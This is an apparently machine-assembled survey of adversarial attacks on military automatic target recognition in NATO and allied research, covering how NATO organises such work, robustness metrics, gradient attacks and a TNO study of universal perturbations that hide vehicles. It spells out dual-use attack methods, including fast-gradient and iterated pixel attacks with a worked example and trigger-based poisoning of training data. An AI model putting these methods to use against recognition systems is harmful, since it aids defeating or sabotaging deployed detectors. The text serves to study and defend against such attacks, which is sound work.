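# Adversarial robustness of automatic target recognition in NATO-sponsored research

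## Target recognition, adversarial attacks and NATO's research bodies

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects, classifies or identifies military objects, such as tanks, ships or seabed mines, in data from cameras, thermal imagers, radar, sonar or other sensors. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect more imagery than analysts can look through, and because a drone or missile may have to find its target without a link to an operator. Most current ATR uses neural networks, models that learn from labelled examples which patterns go with which object. A small, deliberate change to the input can turn a model's correct answer into a confident wrong one, which ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. Researchers in NATO bodies and member states' defence laboratories have studied how an opponent might exploit this weakness and how to defend against it.

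### From sensor data to a named target

When a drone flies over a tank parked in a field, its camera records a grid of pixels, each a set of numbers for brightness and colour. A detector searches the grid for regions that resemble a vehicle, puts a box round each one with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A classifier then scores the contents of each remaining box against a fixed list of labels, such as tank, truck, personnel carrier and car, and picks the label with the highest score. If the image is sharp enough, a further step called identification narrows "tank" down to a particular type. Many modern detectors find the box and choose the label in a single pass, but the two tasks can still fail separately. The software may miss the tank altogether, or find it and label it a truck.

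Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gives a different picture of the same tank. An aircraft sends out radio pulses along a stretch of its flight path, and a processor combines the echoes into one detailed image, as if the aircraft carried an antenna as long as that stretch. Each pixel records how strongly a small patch of ground reflected the pulses back. Corners where metal plates meet at right angles return a lot of energy and appear as bright points. Smooth plates that slope away reflect the energy elsewhere and appear dark, as does the ground behind the tank that the beam does not reach. Ordinary paint barely affects the image, but turning the tank by a few degrees makes some bright points vanish and others appear. The software follows the same steps as before (a search for echoes that stand out from the ground, then a comparison with the types it has learned), but it uses features that cameras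 do not record. An opponent needs metal or a transmitter to disturb those features.

Whatever the sensor, an ATR model depends on its training data, as Edison Mucllari, Aswin Raghavan and Zachary Daniels point out in an abstract for *Automatic Target Recognition XXXV* (2025), a conference of the international optics society SPIE. Developers generally train ATR models on clean, well-labelled samples with a fixed set of target classes, and assume that field data will resemble those samples. Bad weather and unfamiliar vehicles break that assumption, and an opponent can break it deliberately.

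### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, a review of civilian research, that the model is often confident in its mistake. The operator therefore may not see a low confidence score as a warning.

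Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original image and $y$ its correct label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, while keeping $\delta$ within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, usually to any one pixel. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$. Making the software label a tank as an ambulance is harder than making it give any label other than "tank".

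Attacks on a detector can also aim to cause either false negatives or false positives. *Face and Object De-detection* (2021), a set of university slides, reproduces a widely used taxonomy that makes this distinction. In ATR, a false negative is a tank that the software misses, so causing one protects the vehicle. A false positive is a tank reported in an empty field, which wastes the opponent's ammunition and attention.

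The same taxonomy sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's internals, including the numerical weights it learned in training. They can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter raises or lowers the score for "tank", shift all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, and repeat until the label changes. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the family of detector or the training images but not the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the internals. They may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs, or they may have to build their own model, attack it, and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the real target. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited centre in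 Germany, makes a similar distinction between attacks on the classifier's algorithm and attacks by someone with access only to its input.

How much the attacker knows affects how test results should be interpreted. A white-box test approximates the worst case for the defender, since an opponent would seldom have the weights of a fielded system without capturing or stealing one. Partial knowledge is easier to get because many developers adapt publicly available detectors. An attack that succeeds in a white-box test but does not transfer to other models is mostly a risk when hardware is lost.

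### Four routes of attack

An opponent who wants the tank left off the target list, or entered under the wrong name, can go about it in four ways.

Attackers can alter the data after the sensor has recorded it, which is the case the formula above describes most directly. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a paper on attacks against drones, notes that classic perturbations of this kind are too small for a person to see, and that an attacker can compute one for a single image or a "universal" one that works on most images in a collection. The tank itself stays unchanged, but the attacker has to get into the link between camera and software, or into the files, and an opponent with that access might simply delete the image. Laboratory results on altered pixels are therefore better evidence of a model's weakness than of what is likely to happen on the battlefield.

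Attackers can instead put a pattern on the object itself. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of a scene or object, while adversarial camouflage covers much of the object's surface. Patches are usually conspicuous, and *Flying Adversarial Patches* compares them to stickers or murals. The limit is on the area the pattern covers rather than on the change to each pixel. Attackers need access to the object, such as their own tank, but not to the opponent's computers. However, the pattern has to work despite distance, sunlight, mud, the viewing angle, and a camera that may render its colours differently.

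A third route is spoofing, which feeds the sensor false signals so that it reports a target that is absent or the wrong type of target. Against radar, a crew might set metal reflectors on or around the tank so that extra bright points appear in the image, or use a transmitter that sends back false echoes. Against sonar, a decoy can imitate the echo of a submarine or a mine. Armies and navies used decoys long before neural networks existed, but an attacker can now calculate where to place a reflector to mislead a particular model. A reflector bolted to the hull for this purpose is roughly the radar equivalent of a patch used against a camera.

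Data poisoning happens before the model is in service. The attacker alters the training data so that the finished model makes errors, often only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, all labelled "truck". The finished model may score well in every acceptance test and still classify any tank with a yellow square as a truck. The attacker does not need the model's weights, only access to some part of the supply chain, such as a public dataset or a labelling contractor.

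### How NATO organises its research

Most NATO research on target recognition and adversarial attacks runs through the Science and Technology Organization (STO). NATO formed the STO from two older bodies, the Research and Technology Organization and the NATO Undersea Research Centre, after the alliance decided at its 2010 Lisbon summit to reform its agencies, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023). A board of senior national defence scientists governs the STO, which has three executive bodies: the Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels, the Collaboration Support Office in Paris, and the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy.

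Scientific and technical committees, most of them called panels, are responsible for the research. The three most relevant here are Information Systems Technology (IST), Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET), and Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI). Each activity's designation combines its panel's abbreviation with a number. For example, SET-283 and SET-288 are SET task groups on radar. There were seven committees in 2024. NATO STO's *STO Highlights* reports that an eighth, on Technology and Science Incubation, was due to begin work in 2025.

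According to NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024*, anyone in the network may propose an activity, but at least four nations must support it and the committee must endorse it unanimously. The board then approves it unless a member objects within two weeks. The most common form is the research task group, in which national experts work on a problem for up to three years. A symposium gathers papers from many laboratories, which the STO publishes. A lecture series is a two-day course for junior and mid-career scientists. In January 2024 the programme had 343 activities, including 199 task groups. The sensors panel had 47 task groups, more than any other committee. By 2026 the programme had about 460 activities with more than 5,000 scientists and engineers, according to NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air)* (2026).

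NATO pays for very little of this research, and the nations fund their own scientists. *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), a list of new activities for Czech experts from the military research institute VTUSP, states that the STO is not a grant organisation and covers the costs of taking part only in exceptional cases. CMRE, by contrast, has its own staff, laboratories and two research ships, and customers pay it directly for research, including work on mine hunting and anti-submarine warfare.

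*Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), the Chief Scientist's survey of STO research on AI between 2010 and 2021, gives some indication of how much of this effort has gone into attacks on recognition models. It describes a large volume of work on surveillance and reconnaissance and mentions target recognition and image classification at CMRE. Resilience to manipulated input appears under research challenges in the chapter on algorithms, as something scientists still have to work on, and not among the conclusions.

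NATO awards research grants through a separate channel, the Science for Peace and Security (SPS) Programme, which supports civil, security-related projects that bring together scientists from member and partner countries (NATO, 2025). In 2025 the programme received a record 506 proposals and approved 52 projects, according to NATO's *Annual Report 2025*. The projects that the report presents under deterrence and defence include work on artificial intelligence. One, by universities in North Macedonia and Serbia, develops software to detect intrusions into computer networks. Another, by teams in Italy, Pakistan and Estonia, aims to detect drones from the signals of mobile phone networks. Neither concerns attacks on a recognition model. There is no public sign that the programme has funded any such work, but it has awarded money in one form or another since 1958, so the possibility can't be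 ruled out.

### What counts as NATO work, and what the public can read

Nations pay for most of this research, so this report defines NATO work as research that a NATO body published or funded. A paper by a national laboratory in the proceedings of an STO symposium therefore counts as NATO work, although the laboratory's own government probably paid for the experiments. Studies by CMRE also count, regardless of the customer. Allied national work is research by a laboratory or university in a member state, neither published nor funded by a NATO body. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) is an example because the Dutch research council funded it, although its subject is military. Results that members of an STO task group publish in a civilian journal with national funding are also allied national work, though their connection to NATO is worth stating. The third category,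 work from elsewhere, covers all other research.

The label indicates where a result comes from, not its quality, but it affects how much people outside government can find. Granak and colleagues describe three levels of access to STO reports. Some reports are open to everybody. Most of those in their survey are "NATO Unclassified", which still requires a login that the STO gives to staff and to users from member and partner nations. The remaining few are NATO Restricted or above, and the STO website lists their titles and other details but does not provide the reports.

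The 11th Military Sensing Symposium, SET-354, is a likely place for laboratories to present work on deceiving sensors, but the Czech list marks it NATO Restricted, and even further information about it goes only to organisations with a security clearance. Of the sensors panel's 17 activities on the list, 13 are NATO Unclassified, one is Restricted and three are Secret. None has the code for public release. The systems concepts panel's new task group on radio-frequency attack and defence against radar, SCI-368, is also Secret. CMRE put its 2025 annual report online and gave the STO's board a printed version at a higher classification (CMRE, 2026). NATO's researchers may therefore have tried attacks for which no public NATO test exists. The gaps in the public record are probably not random, since governments have most reason to withhold results on equipment they use.

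Some of the material becomes public. In October 2025 the information systems panel held a symposium in McLean, Virginia, on AI security and assurance for military systems (IST-210). The NATO S&T Journal, which is publicly available, invited extended versions of selected papers for a special issue planned for autumn 2026. Authors had to get permission for public release from their own national authorities, so nations control what is published here too.

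The 2025 lecture series SET-336 was more open about the division between classified and unclassified work. It covered the unclassified aspects of "Counter-AI", roughly the means of misleading or disabling an opponent's artificial intelligence, which implies that others are classified. A notice from Slovakia's Armed Forces Academy, *The lecture series activity SET-336/RLS*, records a session there on 12 and 13 June titled "Artificially Intelligent Military Situational Awareness". Wolfgang Koch of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE directed it, and the other lecturers came from a German military university, two American companies and CMRE.

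## What robustness means and how it is measured

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) won the Best Paper Award at the information systems panel's IST-190 symposium on AI in hybrid military operations. Its ten authors came from eight nations and NATO published it, so it counts as NATO work. The standards body ISO defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No laboratory can test every circumstance, so it has to choose which disturbances to try, how to score the model, and how much loss of performance to accept. The same model can look robust or fragile depending on those choices.

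Testers can sort a model's inputs into operational, failure and adversarial domains. For an ATR model, a clear daylight image of a tank would fall in the operational domain, an image too dark or blurred for the model to handle in the failure domain, and an image that an opponent has tampered with in the adversarial domain. These domains can overlap, because a tank crew that knows the software fails at dusk can wait until dusk to move.

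Besides altered images, the NATO research group behind the paper by de Marchi and colleagues was concerned that someone could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile. The buyer might be unable to tell, because the model is too large and complex to inspect. Average accuracy is a poor test for this. If 5 of 1,000 test images show that missile, a detector that ignores it loses only half a percentage point, and if none do, it loses nothing. Testers therefore need a separate score for each type of target. The group also wanted systems that can't be compromised by fake sensor data, and records that let commanders show afterwards why a system recommended an action.

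### Natural and adversarial robustness

Natural robustness is the ability to cope with disturbances that nobody aimed at the model, such as haze, dust, darkness or a dirty lens. Adversarial robustness is the ability to cope with disturbances that an opponent has chosen because they cause errors. The first is an average and the second a worst case. Let $T_s(x)$ be the image $x$ after a disturbance $s$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

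$$R_{\text{nat}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(T_s(x))=y\},\qquad R_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{s\in S}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(T_s(x))=y\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $P$ describes how often each disturbance occurs, and $S$ is the set of disturbances the opponent can produce. Suppose a model mislabels a tank under one dust pattern in a thousand. The model is right 99.9% of the time if the patterns arrive at random, but wrong every time if an opponent can find and reproduce a bad pattern.

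A good score for robustness to natural conditions is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attack, and the reverse is also true. A year of field trials in bad weather may never include the one pattern that an opponent would look for, and an attack on pixels may never produce anything that looks like rain.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a laboratory tests a classifier on 1,000 images and it labels 950 correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. The researchers then attack those 950 images and flip 380 of them to a wrong label, which leaves 570. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly while under a stated attack. With $N$ images and a change $\delta_i$ to image $i$,

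$$\text{RA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\}=\frac{570}{1000}=57\%.$$

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim. Here the researchers attacked only the images that the model had right to begin with, so

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\}}=\frac{380}{950}=40\%.$$

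The 50 images that the model misclassified before the attack count as errors in robust accuracy but are excluded from the attack success rate. If the attack does not alter those 50 images, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, or $0.95\times0.60=0.57$.

Papers can report the result of this experiment as three different percentages. Dividing the 380 flipped images by the 950 that were classified correctly before the attack gives 40%. Dividing them by all 1,000 images gives 38%, and adding the 50 images that were already misclassified raises that to 43%. Someone who compared the 38% with the 43% would wrongly conclude that one attack was stronger, when only the calculation differs.

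The two metrics can also rank models in opposite orders. A second model might get only 600 of the 1,000 images right without the attack and 180 of those wrong under it. Its attack success rate would be 30%, which looks better than the first model's 40%. But because it started with fewer correct answers, it would be right on only 420 images under attack, compared with 570 for the first model, so an operator should prefer the first.

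The numerator is smaller for a targeted attack because it counts only the images that received the label the attackers wanted. If they wanted "ambulance" and 95 of the 380 images whose labels flipped received that label, the targeted success rate is 10%. The other 285 count as failures for the attackers, although the software misclassified them too.

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack at a particular budget. A stronger attack might reduce the 57% to 20% with no change to the model, so a measured value is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attack within that budget. High robust accuracy against a weak attack is little evidence of robustness, so readers need to know the budget, what the attacker knew and how long the attack ran. Sampling error also makes a result of 57% on 1,000 images uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

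### The smallest change that works, and the largest that cannot

Researchers can also turn the question round and measure how big a change has to be before the model fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, set out the usual definition, which dates from 2016. In the notation used here it is

$$\Delta(x,f)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}.$$

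$\Delta$ is the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the model's output. Averaging $\Delta$ over the test images gives a robustness score for the whole model. Researchers cannot try every possible change, so they run an attack and record the size of the change it finds. A better attack might find a smaller change, so the published score tends to overstate the model's robustness.

The size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ can be measured in different ways. One common measure is the largest change to any single value in the image, and another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, moving every value by 8 of the 255 brightness steps gives 0.03 on the first measure and about 12 on the second. A budget of 3 on the second measure is therefore far stricter than it sounds.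 Neither measure suits a printed patch well, because the patch may cover only 5% of the image but can turn black pixels white, which is the largest possible change on the first measure.

An average also hides how much the safe zones vary. Suppose it takes 8 steps to change one model's answer on every test image, while for another model it takes 1 step on half the images and 15 on the other half. Both models average 8 steps, but an opponent limited to 4 could change half of the second model's answers and none of the first's.

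A certified radius comes from a proof instead of an attack. It is a distance $r(x)$ for which someone has shown mathematically that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\leq r(x).$$

The true smallest successful perturbation is therefore at least as large as the certified radius, and no larger than the smallest one any attack has found. In one common method, randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, the certified radius on the second ruler is

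$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $r$ is about 0.58. If an attacker spread that change evenly over the 150,528 values, each would move by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee holds against every attack of that size, including ones nobody has invented, but it covers very small changes and applies only to the majority vote, not to the original model working alone.

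### Loss of detection precision

A detector has to find the tank as well as name it, so counting correct labels isn't enough. Testers first decide whether each reported box matches a real target, usually by dividing the area that the reported and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. If the result exceeds a set value, often 0.5, the box counts as correct. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more targets but lets in more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, as the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

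$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,\qquad \text{loss}=\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{attacked}},$$

where mAP is the mean of AP over the target types. If an attack brings mAP from 0.80 to 0.48, one paper may report a loss of 32 points and another a loss of 40%, and both are right.

Average precision can completely miss a successful attack. Suppose a detector gives every tank a score of 0.9 and never scores a false box above 0.3. A pattern on the tanks lowers their scores to 0.4. The tanks still rank above all the false boxes, so average precision does not change. But if the operator's display discards everything below 0.5, it will show no tanks. Similarly, an attack that fills an empty field with faint false tanks barely affects average precision if they all rank below the real ones, yet a display with a low threshold would show them. For ATR, a tester needs average precision as well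 as the recall and number of false alarms at the threshold operators will use.

### Raising a disturbance until the model fails

Chemists titrate a solution by adding a reagent drop by drop until it changes colour. Testers can do much the same with a model: add a little haze, check the output, add more, and note the level at which the output first fails. If $s$ is the severity of the disturbance, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum, the result for one image is

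$$s^*(x)=\min\{s: f(T_s(x))\text{ fails}\}.$$

The smallest successful perturbation applies the same idea to an attack instead of haze. Titration can locate the limit beyond which operators should stop trusting the software, whereas a test at fixed levels gives only the failure rate at those levels.

Pettersen and Zhu applied this procedure to four detectors for self-driving cars. Their study is allied national work from a British university, on a civilian subject. They simulated fog, rain, snow, darkness, excessive brightness, lens flare and shadow, raised each in steps, and averaged the points of first failure over the images. The detector Faster R-CNN lasted until 71.9% of maximum severity on average, while the YOLO models, which run faster, failed at about 43%. A failure meant that the label changed or that the new box no longer overlapped enough with the old one. By that definition,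 a model that calls a car a truck in both clear weather and fog has not failed, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy on clean images. Severity is also a simulator setting, so someone would have to match "72% fog" to visibility in metres before it could become a rule for drone crews.

Training on simulated bad weather improved the detectors' scores, but with diminishing returns, and too much of it made robustness decline again.

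*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, is the closest military counterpart. It tested how much of a picture could be hidden before a classifier stopped recognising the vehicle. The paper's keywords include two European Defence Fund projects but no NATO activity, so it is allied national work. CLIP is a family of models trained to match pictures with text, which lets them label a vehicle from its name without seeing labelled examples. The team collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72, Leopard 2 and BMP-1, then covered the pictures in grey in steps of 5%, from 0% to 100%. The masks included large connected shapes, such as an edge sliding across the picture or six vertical bars, and scattered ones, such as streaks of rain or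 flakes of snow one to three pixels wide.

They did not stop at the first failure but averaged accuracy over the whole range and divided by the accuracy on clean images. With $n$ steps and accuracy $A_i$ after step $i$, this normalised area under the curve is

$$\text{NAUC}=\frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}.$$

One model with a clean accuracy of 81.0% scored 81.1% for bars and 78.8% for the sliding edge, but only 62.2% for rain and 60.4% for snow. With around 80% of the picture hidden, its accuracy had fallen by 21.6 points for bars and 60.2 points for rain. Maps of the areas that influenced a smaller model's answer suggest why. When the edge slid across, the model kept using the visible part of the vehicle. With 20% rain, the areas it used had begun to shift into the background, and with 70% most of them were outside the vehicle.

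Clean accuracy did not predict these differences. Two of the older CLIP models labelled 34.8% of clean images correctly. Under snow, the transformer, which compares small squares of the picture with one another, scored 60.0%, while the convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture, scored 38.2%.

However, dividing by $A_0$ can make a weak model look robust. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the last layer of one model on military vehicles, which raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0% but cut its snow score from 54.0% to 36.0%. They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow, which was about 30% before retraining and 32% after. The retrained model lost a larger share of its correct answers, but it started with so many more that its average accuracy in snow was no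 worse. Attack success rate can mislead in the same way, because a weak model has few correct answers to lose.

The experiment was also small, with roughly 540 test images and one run of each evaluation, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The gap between bars and rain, however, is far too large to be chance. The percentages measure how much of the whole image is covered, not how much of the vehicle, so an edge that slides in from the left may hide only grass at first.

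### A muddy tank

A classifier hardened against small pixel changes might correctly identify the tanks in 950 of 1,000 clean images. If the best attack with a budget of 8 brightness steps makes it misclassify only 10 of those 950, its robust accuracy is 94% and the attack success rate is 1%. The same classifier might still recognise the same tanks in only 500 of 1,000 new photographs taken after they have driven through a wet field.

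None of the pixel tests would have predicted the drop in accuracy caused by mud, which might darken green paint by 60 steps across half the hull, far outside a budget of 8. Robust accuracy at that budget is still 94%, the smallest successful perturbation is more than 8 steps for nearly all the images, and any certified radius remains valid. A detector would also lose little average precision under the same pixel attack. Titration with haze would not help, because haze does not cover wheels and tracks. The same formulas can be applied with mud in place of the attack, and would then give an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 47% of the correct answers, but the laboratory has to think of mud and photograph it or simulate it convincingly. The grey masks in the TNO experiment are a rough substitute. Their results suggest that fine splashes could do more harm than one thick layer on the side of the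 hull, but the experiment did not test real mud.

Training a model to resist tiny perturbations can make it less robust to meaningful changes such as haze. A plausible reason is that the model learns to ignore faint contrast. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps can brighten a dark tank by 8 and darken the grass behind it by 8, which removes any contrast of up to 16. A model trained to withstand this attack learns to disregard contrasts that faint. In clear air, the tank may differ from the grass by 20 steps, which the model can still use. Haze that lets 40% of the light through reduces the difference to 8, and the hardened model may then miss the tank, while an ordinary model could still use the faint outline. A laboratory that reports only adversarial robustness after hardening could therefore report an improvement even though the model has become worse at recognising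 targets in haze.

Realistic disturbances are one remedy. The software company Kitware is developing the Natural Robustness Toolkit under a US defence programme rather than a NATO one. The toolkit alters images to match stated properties of a sensor and a scene, such as the optics of a camera that the developers do not yet have. According to *SPIE Defense + Commercial Sensing 2024*, Kitware's notice of its conference talks, adding such images to a dataset worked better than the usual random changes to pixels, though the company was describing its own product.

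### Tests before deployment

Metrics help someone decide whether to field a system only if there is a rule for what counts as good enough. *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, by Anaudov, Chua and colleagues at the company Resaro, proposes a way to set such a rule for software that spots hostile drones in ordinary and infrared video. The paper counts as NATO work because a Chinese repost, *用于快速反无人机系统测试与部署的可信计算机视觉* (2025), lists NATO as the publisher.

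One paper argues that public benchmarks often don't reflect the drones and imagery a particular user faces, while tests built for one customer take a lot of resources. Its framework sets criteria for building an in-house reference dataset and measuring its properties, including how hard each target is to detect. Grading difficulty matters because a model can score 95% on a dataset of large drones against blue sky and miss most of the small ones in front of trees. The framework also includes checklists for testing a model before deployment, and the results feed into go/no-go criteria for the decision-maker. A common set of tests would also let allied agencies compare products without each repeating the work.

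The authors distinguish between decisions under certainty, under risk (where the probabilities are known) and under uncertainty (where they are not). Testing is meant to move a decision from uncertainty to risk. This works for weather. If a model misses 10% of drones in fog and there is fog on 30 days a year, a commander can plan around it. Attacks have no such fixed frequency, because an opponent chooses when and how to carry them out. The framework's abstract concerns reliability in varied real-world conditions and does not mention deliberate attempts to fool the model. A commander would need a separate worst-case test before treating a "go" as covering attacks as well as weather.

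Specialists in military signatures, meaning how visible equipment is to sensors, have begun to discuss the two kinds of robustness together. SPIE's *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), the proceedings of a conference in Madrid that September, has a section called "AI and Counter-AI". The section begins with "Assessment of AI classifier robustness under atmospheric effects" and continues with two papers on adversarial patches. The subjects overlap because the air between a camera and a vehicle blurs both the vehicle and any patch on it. A patch that works at 20 metres may therefore fail at 500, where the classifier may also be less able to recognise the tank itself. To separate the two effects, a tester needs pictures from both distances with and without the patch.

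## Altered pixels and poisoned training data

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps has too many combinations to try, but can calculate a harmful one with the same mathematics that developers use to train the model. During training, software measures the model's error on an image $x$ as a number called the loss, $L(x,y)$, which is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The software calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A gradient attack adjusts the pixels to raise the loss and leaves the weights unchanged.

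### How a gradient attack works

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the number is positive, the attacker brightens the pixel, and if it is negative, they darken it. The one-step version, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full perturbation budget:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

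Take a toy model that looks at three pixels and chooses between "tank" and "not tank". It calculates a score $z=0.05x_1-0.04x_2+0.02x_3-3$ and turns it into a probability of "tank", $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\ln p$, so its gradient for each pixel is $-(1-p)$ times that pixel's weight. Pixels of 100, 60 and 50 give a score of 0.6 and a probability of 65%. With a budget of 8 steps, the attack changes them as follows:

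| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Value after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +0.05 | −0.018 | 92 |
| 2 | 60 | −0.04 | +0.014 | 68 |
| 3 | 50 | +0.02 | −0.007 | 42 |

The score falls to −0.28 and the probability to 43%, so the model labels the image "not tank". Of the eight ways to move all three pixels by 8 steps, only this one changes the label. Random noise is even less likely to work on a full-sized image with 150,000 pixel values, because random changes mostly cancel out, while the calculated ones all push the score the same way.

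The iterated version takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left[x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Iteration gains nothing in the example above, because each pixel always affects the score in the same direction. In a real network, the direction can change as the pixel's value changes. Suppose the third pixel contributed $0.0125(x_3-46)^2$ to the score instead, and the constant were −2, making the original score 0.8. A single step of 8 takes the third pixel from 50 to 42, where it contributes as much as it did at 50, and leaves the score at 0.08, which is still "tank". Two steps of 4 leave the third pixel at 46, where its contribution is lowest, and bring the score down to −0.12, which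 is "not tank".

In a targeted attack, the attacker moves the pixels against the gradient of $L(x,t)$, which makes the wrong label $t$ more likely.

### One pattern for every frame

A camera that records 30 frames a second would need 30 new calculations a second, each using the model's weights. A universal perturbation avoids this. The attacker calculates one pattern $v$ in advance, from a collection of $n$ images, and afterwards only has to add it to whatever the camera records:

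$$\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+v,\,y_i)\quad\text{with no value of }v\text{ larger than }\varepsilon.$$

The software adds the current pattern to some of the images, updates the pattern with a gradient step, trims it to stay within the limit on pixel changes, and repeats with more images. The final pattern is usually weaker than a perturbation made for one image, because it has to work on all of them.

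Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), tested a universal perturbation on detectors for military vehicles. They work at TNO and SPIE published the paper, so it is allied national work. They used a public database of videos in which nine vehicles drive in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. Seven are Soviet military types, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and the other two are a pickup truck and an SUV. The videos were filmed in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared, which records heat, by day and night.

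The team trained a YOLOv3 detector on these videos and then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that the box contains anything of interest. The objectness gradient attack takes an empty list of detections, $\varnothing$, as the desired answer and changes the pattern to bring the detector closer to it:

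$$v\leftarrow\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left[v-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_v L(x+v,\varnothing)\right)\right].$$

Van Lier and colleagues call the pattern a "patch", although it covers the whole frame. They trained one for each budget from 4 to 11 brightness steps on the daytime infrared videos. Some of the results, averaged over the test videos, were:

| Budget (steps out of 255) | mAP | Precision | Recall |
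|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | 72% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 85% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 17% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 67% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 9% | 4% |
| 11 | 0.00 | 2% | 2% |

At 4 steps, the detector still found as many vehicles as before, although its mAP had fallen by a third. At 8 steps it found almost none. The results in between are erratic. The detector found 14% of vehicles at 5 steps but 37% at 6. Any pattern allowed at 5 steps is also allowed at 6, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the limit rises. The training must have missed better patterns, and a more persistent attacker might hide almost all the vehicles with fewer than 8 steps.

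The team used 8 steps for the remaining tests. A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced mAP at the other seven distances from 0.55 to 0.07 on average, a loss of about 89%. The paper's abstract reports a median loss above 95% across distances, but the median of the seven published values is 90%. At 1,000 metres, mAP fell from 0.86 to 0.09. The complete failure at 4,500 metres is less informative, because the detector scored only 0.10 there without any attack. Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by about 1%, and the trained pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16%, so the arrangement of the pixels causes most of the loss.

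Patterns trained only on the BMP-2 and the SUV also worked on the other seven vehicles. They reduced mAP by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light, each of which had its own detector and pattern. In visible light, the score for the T-72 fell from 0.93 to 0.20, and the score for the BTR-70 personnel carrier fell from 0.92 to 0.41.

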